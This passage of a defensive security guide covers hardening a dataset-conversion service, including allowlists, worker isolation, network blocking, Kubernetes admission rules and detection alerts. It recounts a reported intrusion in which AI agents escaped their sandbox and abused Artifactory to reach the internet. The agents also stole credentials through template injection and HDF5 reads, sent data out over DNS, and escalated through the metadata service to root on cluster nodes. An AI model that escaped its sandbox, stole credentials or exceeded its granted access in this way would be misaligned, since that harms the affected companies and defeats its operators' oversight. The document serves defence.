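`SECURE` also blocks references to `self`, which could expose the template's internals, and blocks output that looks like a Python function. The documented restrictions don't forbid arithmetic, so both test expressions would presumably render.

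The filter list excludes `attr`, the filter behind the 2025 sandbox escape. Converting values to plain data removes many objects an attacker could start from, but it leaves strings, whose `format()` method was used in earlier escapes, so security still depends on the sandbox. The output checks run after the template and can't undo anything it did. Limiting the size of a template doesn't limit how many rows a service renders it for.

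For most errors, the user sees the same general message that the template is invalid. This prevents the leak that fsspec's `int()` errors could cause, but it makes honest mistakes harder to find.

NVIDIA puts the choice of renderer in `RunConfig`, the settings for a run. A service should fill in that object itself. If it copied the object from the submitted request, anyone who submits a request could select the `NATIVE` renderer.

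### Allowlists for keys, prefixes, references and URLs

Operators use several kinds of allowlist to control which files a loader may open, because refusing to render does not restrict this. Each kind covers a different part of the configuration.

| What the list covers | Example rule | What honest users lose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration keys | `config_name`, `data_files` and `sep` | Unusual loader options | A harmful value under a permitted key |
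| File-system prefixes | `hf` only | Data in other storage | Addresses inside a permitted file |
| External references | Files in the dataset's own folder | Archives spread over several places | Kinds of reference the checker doesn't know |
| URLs | One host | Data on the author's own server | Strangers' files on that host |

An allowlist of keys takes little effort and blocks fields that should never come from outside. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* reported on a fake language model that the security company JFrog had found. Its `config.json` used a key called `auto_map` to point to the attacker's Python files, which ran if somebody loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. A loader that accepted only the keys it needed for a standard model would have refused that file, but it would still have accepted any path under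 `data_files`.

Prefix lists need a rule for addresses that have no prefix. In fsspec, a program can give the reference file system a dictionary of permitted storage systems, for example only `https`. An entry that begins with `file://` fails because the dictionary has no such key. But unless the program also sets a rule for addresses without a prefix, fsspec reads them from the local disk. An operator who tested only a `file://` address could see the error and wrongly assume that the local disk was out of reach.

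A URL allowlist is weaker when a permitted host accepts uploads from the public, because an address on a site like Hugging Face may lead to the attacker's own repository. In the JFrog case, the malware also sent stolen data out through Hugging Face. URL checks also have to cover redirects, because a permitted address can send the loader to one that is not on the list.

These lists work best together. A loader for the weather archive could accept three keys, require the `hf` prefix, refuse external references and confirm that each resolved file belongs to the uploader's own repository.

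### A check covers only its own operation

Hugging Face's URL allowlist worked on remote fetches but had no effect on a local read inside the HDF5 library. A check can also cover one operation and miss another within a single library. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) describes a case in versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 of the Transformers library, which asks users for consent before running a publisher's custom text-generation code. If the user declines, the library doesn't run the code, but it has already downloaded the Python file to a cache on the user's disk, where the file stays.

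This is less serious than running the code, but a later load might take the file from the cache and treat it as approved. CERT/CC advises checking consent before any download or write. No patch was available when it published the note on 1 September 2026.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had a more serious version of the problem. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the library's safeguard against custom code.

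To find such gaps, a reviewer can list everything the worker does with a file, including fetching, saving, parsing, rendering, opening references and running code, and note which check precedes each step. If a step has no check, the operator should add one or remove the step.

### Why blocklists do worse

A blocklist rejects text that looks suspicious and accepts the rest. If a filter rejects `7*7`, an uploader can write `7 * 7`, `50 - 1` or `(7)*7` and still get 49. A filter that rejects double braces misses `{% if 7*7 == 49 %}yes{% endif %}`, which also makes Jinja2 evaluate the multiplication. JSON lets authors write any character as a numeric code, so the braces may not appear in the raw file.

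Blocklists also reject harmless text. A dataset of programming questions may well contain double braces and internal Python names, and a service that only stores and displays this text does not need to block it.

An allowlist blocks an expression that nobody anticipated, and the operator finds out when a user complains, whereas a blocklist lets the expression run. Jinja2's developers had the second problem with a single method, `format()`, which attackers kept reaching by routes the sandbox did not cover.

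Scanners that look for known malware share this weakness. Five hours after the fake language model appeared, the same account published another malicious one under a new name, and it drew no warning from Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. Scanning is still useful for removing known threats from a public site, but a loader should not render a template just because a scan found nothing.

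### Rules for agents that choose a loader

A conversion service uses the loader its programmers picked, but a language-model agent may read an error message, search the documentation and try another library. The agent's operator therefore has to restrict its choice of loader as well as the file.

The agent should first use an ordinary program to inspect the file as text. The program can parse JSON with a plain JSON parser and YAML with a safe loader, which builds only simple values, and then search every string for braces, prefixes and absolute paths. It should return a short report of the format, size, recognised keys and any problems, because giving the model the raw text would expose it to prompt injection.

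For binary files, the program should accept formats it recognises and refuse everything else. A Parquet file starts with the characters `PAR1`. An HDF5 file usually starts with its own signature, but the format allows other data before it, so a program that tries to block HDF5 files by checking only the first bytes could miss some.

Next, the agent should use a reader that doesn't evaluate anything in the file, such as a plain CSV or JSON parser. For larger tables, DuckDB (2026) describes how its database can query CSV and Parquet files on Hugging Face without downloading the dataset first. DuckDB offers this as a convenience, not as a defence, but a query that names one Parquet file doesn't need the uploader's YAML. The query needs limits, since DuckDB can also open local files. The operator can write the query in advance and let the model supply only a number of rows and a file name, which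 the program checks.

The model must not be able to change the setting that permits rendering. In fsspec, `simple_templates` is an ordinary argument of the call, so an agent that writes its own Python can turn it off. It may do so for an innocent reason. By default, fsspec skips `gen` rules without an error, and Zarr treats missing pieces of an array as holding a default value. The weather archive might therefore open normally but contain only blanks. A helpful model would look for the cause, find the option and set it to `False`. An explicit error message that the operator forbids these rules would give the model less reason to experiment.

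The operator can put the loader behind a tool that accepts only a dataset's name and fixes the rendering option in its own code. When the tool refuses a file, the agent should report the refusal and stop, without trying a more permissive loader. If a person approves an exception, it should apply only to that version of the file, because the uploader can change the file later.

The tool must also run in a separate process if the model can execute its own Python. Otherwise the model can import fsspec directly and call it with any arguments.

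## Isolating the worker and detecting an attack

Running the loader in a separate process limits an attack only if the operator also limits what that process can reach. Once an expression in the weather archive has run on a worker, or an HDF5 file has made the worker read a local path, the attacker can use whatever the worker can use. At Hugging Face, that included service credentials and a route into the rest of the cluster. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) finds that once the agents could run code, nearly every later step used credentials that the systems accepted by design or permissions already granted.

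### One worker for each file

A service can start a new container for each uploaded file, always from the same image, and destroy the container when the conversion ends or a time limit expires. The program that starts the containers runs elsewhere and never opens the file.

This would have inconvenienced the agents in July, because their command script ran on the workers. With a limit of two minutes per file, they would have had to upload another dataset every two minutes to keep it running. A fresh container also stops an uploader from tampering with the next conversion. It does little to prevent token theft, because reading the environment takes a fraction of a second and a stolen token still works after the container is gone.

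### A worker with nothing to steal

The operator can make the container's file system read-only and provide one small temporary directory for output. The image should contain only what the conversion needs. Leaving out the shell and download tools breaks many ready-made attack commands, but an attacker who can run Python can open files and network connections without them.

A read-only file system does not stop an attacker from reading files. The Linux kernel generates `/proc/self/environ` for every process, so the operator can't get rid of it by removing files from the image and has to remove the secrets instead. Some operators move secrets from the environment into a file, but this would not have helped Hugging Face, because the HDF5 technique could read any file the worker could.

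A worker needs no secrets if other processes do the privileged work. A fetcher holds the storage credential, downloads the dataset and puts it in a directory the worker can read. The worker writes its table to the temporary directory, and a publisher collects it from there. The fetcher should only copy bytes. If it also follows references in the configuration, it is a loader too and needs the same isolation.

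By default, Kubernetes gives each container a token for the cluster's control interface. OpenAI reports that an agent used a worker's token to read the credential for a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. A file converter doesn't need this token, and setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` leaves it out.

### Blocking the metadata service

The temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service belong to the node, the machine on which a container runs. From there, trackr.live describes the agents' route as follows:

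1. They used the credentials to sign a proof of identity for Amazon's cloud and packaged it as a login token. The cluster accepted them as the node.
2. As the node, they asked the cluster for tokens belonging to its storage driver, the software that attaches disks to containers. The tokens were valid for 24 hours.
3. They asked the cluster what the driver was allowed to do, and learned that it could create containers anywhere in the cluster.
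4. They created a privileged container, which has almost all the permissions of the machine itself, and gave it access to the machine's whole disk. This made them root, the unrestricted administrator, on the node.

Every request used a documented feature. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described the same route three years earlier. SecureLayer7 says that when containers can reach the metadata service, it is usually because nobody changed the default.

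A network rule that blocks workers from reaching the service's address stops this chain at its first step. Elastic recommends such a rule, and Hugging Face adopted one after the intrusion. Amazon also lets operators limit how many network hops the service's reply may travel, and a limit of one normally keeps the reply from reaching a container. The hop limit doesn't protect containers that share the machine's own network, and an attacker who is already root on the node can get around both measures.

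Blocking workers' access to the metadata service also makes attacks easier to notice. Microsoft points out that AI workloads often have legitimate reasons to call the service, so a call from a compromised container looks routine in the logs. If workers are never supposed to call it, a single attempt justifies an alert.

### Denying outbound connections

An allowlist of sites would have let the agents' command channel through, because the channel ran over Hugging Face's own site, which the workers had to reach. If separate components handle fetching and publishing, the worker needs no network access, and the operator can block every connection it attempts.

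Blocking the worker's network access has to include DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, reports that the agents sent out data in DNS requests. A lookup of `north.example.org` eventually reaches a server chosen by the owner of `example.org`, who can then read the word `north`. A firewall that blocks connections but allows DNS lookups doesn't prevent this.

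Some workers must reach one or two network destinations. For those, Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, recommends a proxy with an allowlist. But every service on the list is a possible way out. OpenAI's test environment denied direct internet access and let agents install software through Artifactory, a package server. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it fetch things from the internet for them. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment and now enforces network limits both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so that one mistake doesn't open the network.

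Denying connections would not have stopped the HDF5 file read, whose results left through the dataset preview.

### Publishing under another identity

The publisher should have its own identity with permission to write results. The worker should lack that permission, so that code running on it can't overwrite other people's datasets. The publisher should check the table's size and column types, and must not pass the contents to a template engine.

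Stolen data will be hard to recognise. Searching the table for the service's own tokens might catch a careless attacker, but a text search won't find a token stored as a column of one-byte numbers, the format the agents probably used. Converting such columns back to text before searching would help until an attacker chose another number type or spread a token over several columns.

### Rules for the whole cluster

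A Kubernetes cluster's admission rules should refuse privileged containers and any container that accesses the host machine's disk or shares its network or process list. According to SecureLayer7, Hugging Face had no rule that rejected privileged containers or access to the disk. The agents spread to eleven machines, and their containers came back when somebody deleted them.

Storage drivers often need privileged containers, so operators tend to exempt the part of the cluster where the drivers run from admission rules. The agents had the driver's identity, so such an exemption could have let them create privileged containers. Operators also need to restrict the driver's permission to create containers. Admission rules don't affect a privileged container that is already running, and OpenAI describes an agent that became root by entering a privileged workload rather than creating one.

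The agents then read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys. Encrypting the secrets on disk does not prevent this, because the cluster decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them. One secret was a signing key that the agents could use to issue themselves valid identity tokens. trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in a service that signs without revealing it. A program in front of the service also needs to check each request, because an attacker who can request any signature doesn't need to steal the key. Tailscale, whose VPN the agents entered with another stolen key, says that workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With federation, a program proves its identity each time instead of storing a long-lived key.

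Some of Hugging Face's restrictions did work. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) lists 84 denied operations on the credential store, a failed connection to a managed database that had an allowlist, and a malicious build script that an execution policy blocked.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

An ordinary container shares the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let an attacker escape the container. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's systems used a published kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to escape from a container and become root on the host machine.

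gVisor is a program that sits between a container and the kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and passes only a restricted set to the real kernel. A small virtual machine goes further and gives the worker a kernel of its own, running on simulated hardware.

| Boundary | What an attacker must break to reach the machine | Main extra cost |
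|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared kernel | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the kernel through a restricted set of calls | Slower system calls |
| Small virtual machine | The software that simulates the hardware, often after the worker's own kernel | Start-up time and memory for another kernel |

How much isolation slows the service depends on the files. A worker that unpacks thousands of small images makes many system calls and may run noticeably slower under gVisor, while one that decompresses a few large arrays may hardly be affected. A virtual machine's start-up time matters more if the service creates one for every file and most files are tiny. An operator can compare the options by timing the same few hundred conversions under each boundary.

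OpenAI chose small virtual machines for all workloads in the affected environment. This is sensible for code that may contain an unknown exploit, but it is only part of the protection. On 9 July, two agents had separately gained root access inside the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI doesn't describe either agent breaking out of its virtual machine, but one got out over the network through Artifactory.

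Agents also became root in a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its isolation held, but this is limited evidence of the isolation's strength. The container already gave the agents the internet access they were trying to get, so they may have had little reason to attack its boundary.

A stronger boundary would probably have changed little at Hugging Face, because the agents reached the node through permissions the cluster had granted and did not need a kernel exploit. An operator with limited time should remove the secrets and close the network first.

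### Which controls would have worked in July

The table below is an inference from the published accounts, mainly those of OpenAI and trackr.live. Each row assumes that Hugging Face had added only the control in that row. The table leaves out the step in which the template runs, because none of the controls prevents it.

| Control | Theft of secrets by file read | Command channel | Node credentials | Privileged container | Cluster secrets |
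|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New worker for each file | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Slowed | Slowed |
| Read-only, nearly empty file system | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No secrets on the worker | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Slowed |
| No metadata access | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Slowed | Slowed |
| No outbound network | Missed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
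| Separate publishing identity | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No privileged containers | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| gVisor or small virtual machine | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The network row is the most optimistic. It holds only if the rule also blocks the metadata service and the cluster's control interface, which an operator should test from inside a worker. It also covers only attacks that go through the worker. The agents could have used credentials from the file read to try to access any Hugging Face service that accepts connections from the internet.

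A separate publishing identity protects published datasets from tampering. Hugging Face found no tampering, so this measure would not have stopped any step of the attack, but it is still worth having because the next attacker may want to alter data.

The first row has "slowed" rather than "stopped" because the agents could upload datasets easily and were very persistent. A control that only made them start again would have delayed them by hours at most.

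### Finding the flaw in source code

CodeQL is GitHub's tool for searching source code for security flaws. Its template-injection query for Python follows a value from the place where it enters a program to the place where the program uses it as a template. GitHub's documentation gives three examples:

- A program takes text from a web request and passes it to `Template()`. The query reports this.
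- A program uses a fixed template and passes the visitor's name as a value. The query accepts this.
- A program passes text from a web request to `SandboxedEnvironment`. The query accepts this too.

GitHub rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the query's precision "high", which means that GitHub expects few false alarms. It doesn't publish a measured false-alarm rate with the label.

The CodeQL query treats the sandbox as safe, so it won't flag an outdated Jinja2 with a known escape or a template that loops until the worker times out. The examples all start with a web request, whereas a dataset worker reads its configuration from a file. To check whether CodeQL covers this case, the operator can write a short function that reads a YAML file and passes one field to `Template()`, then run the query on it. If the query reports nothing, it needs a custom rule that treats uploaded files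 as untrusted.

Scanning the service's own code might not have found the flaw at Hugging Face, because the call to Jinja2 was probably in fsspec. A scan can also fail to trace a value that one program saves and another renders later.

### Submitting `{{ 7*7 }}` in every field

A regression test, which programmers run after each change to catch old faults that have come back, can look for template evaluation directly. This one takes a sample configuration and replaces one value at a time:

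```python
PROBE = "north{{ 7*7 }}south"

def variants(node):
    if isinstance(node, (str, int)):
        yield PROBE
    elif isinstance(node, dict):
        for key, value in node.items():
            for new in variants(value):
                yield {**node, key: new}
    elif isinstance(node, list):
        for i, value in enumerate(node):
            for new in variants(value):
                yield node[:i] + [new] + node[i+1:]

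for config in variants(sample):
    result = convert(config)   # output, errors and logs, as text
    assert "north49south" not in result
```

The extra words prevent false alarms, since a table of weather readings may well contain the number 49. The test covers errors and logs because some results end up there, as with fsspec's `int()` errors.

Unlike CodeQL, the test runs the installed version of every library, so it can catch a flaw introduced by an upgrade. It also fails if a sandboxed engine renders the field, as it should, because the field should never be treated as a template.

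The test can only check fields that appear in the sample. It would have missed the old fsspec behaviour unless the sample included both a reference file and a `gen` rule. Other template engines use different delimiters and need their own probes, and a field that takes bare expressions needs `7*7` without braces.

The test also misses a loader that evaluates the expression and discards the result. To catch this, the test can temporarily replace Jinja2's `Environment.compile` with a function that records every template it receives, and fail if any contains the probe.

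### Scanning uploads without following references

A service can scan each upload for references before a worker converts it. For JSON and YAML, the scanner lists every address, every path and every string that contains double braces, without opening any of them.

The Python library h5py can report a reference in an HDF5 file without following it. A dataset's `external` property lists the outside files with their offsets and sizes, and `is_virtual` identifies virtual datasets. Calling `get()` with `getlink=True` returns a description of a link instead of the object it points to. The scanner has to make this call before it opens an object, because opening the object normally follows the link.

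A validity check is no substitute because, as Heber notes, the agents' HDF5 files were valid. The scanner also has to parse an untrusted file, possibly one like the file that caused the heap over-read in July, so it needs the same isolation as the worker.

### Alerts while the worker runs

Elastic has matched its published detection rules to the stages of the July intrusion. It recommends watching for a worker that starts a shell or a download tool, a process that collects credentials, unusual use of those credentials, and a connection to an unfamiliar destination. Elastic advises leaving these alerts on even when an approved AI agent started the process, because an attacker's code runs under the same name.

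| What the alert looks for | Example of an Elastic rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A shell or download tool | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server | Code that stays inside the worker's Python process |
| Credential collection | Environment Variable Secret Collection | Secrets that the code reads from its own memory |
| A new destination | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service | Traffic to a site the worker normally uses |
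| Use of stolen credentials | Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API | Stolen credentials used outside the cluster |

The biggest gap in detection is code that runs inside the Python process, because a Jinja2 expression can open files and make connections without starting another program. But the agents also ran operating-system commands, which a rule that flags new processes could have detected. The first command ran at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and noze puts the first privileged container at 19:53, so a quick alert could have given responders more than three and a half hours to act before then.

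The HDF5 read started no process, but a monitor that records file access could report a worker that opens `/proc/self/environ`. Python programs rarely open that file, because they get their environment when they start, so this alert should produce fairly few false alarms. However, code running in the process can read the same values from memory without opening a file.

Alerts based on a site's reputation would also have worked poorly. According to noze, the agents relied on public services such as text-sharing sites, request-capture services and Hugging Face's own datasets, most of which have excellent reputations. If a worker is allowed no connections, the operator can alert on every attempted connection without judging its destination.

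Cluster logs show what an attacker does with the credentials afterwards, but only if logging is turned on. Amazon's Kubernetes service leaves its control plane logs off by default. According to trackr.live, a request to list one's own permissions is a useful signal, especially if it comes from a node. Requests for new tokens are much noisier because Kubernetes renews tokens all the time, and trackr.live expects security staff to mute a simple alert on them within a day. A better rule checks whether the node requesting the token is running a container that uses that account. This requires an up-to-date list of which containers run where, and the alert can fail silently if the list stops updating.

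Elastic doesn't publish false-alarm rates for its rules. trackr.live declines to estimate one for permission requests because the rate depends on what a cluster runs, and it suggests recording normal activity for a couple of weeks first. Elastic also doesn't claim to catch attack tools built specifically to evade its rules.

A decoy credential could cover part of the gap that the file read exposed. The operator puts a realistic but useless token in the worker's environment and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its own systems. In July, the file read succeeded at 04:38 UTC, and the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04, eleven hours before the first command. Other agents then tried some of those credentials, so they might well have tried a decoy too. An attacker who only wanted the worker's source code would not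 trigger the alert.

If the service uses a new worker for each file, it can also respond to an alert automatically. It can stop the worker, keep a copy of the file for investigators and block further uploads from the account. If the alert was false, one conversion has failed and somebody has to unblock the account.
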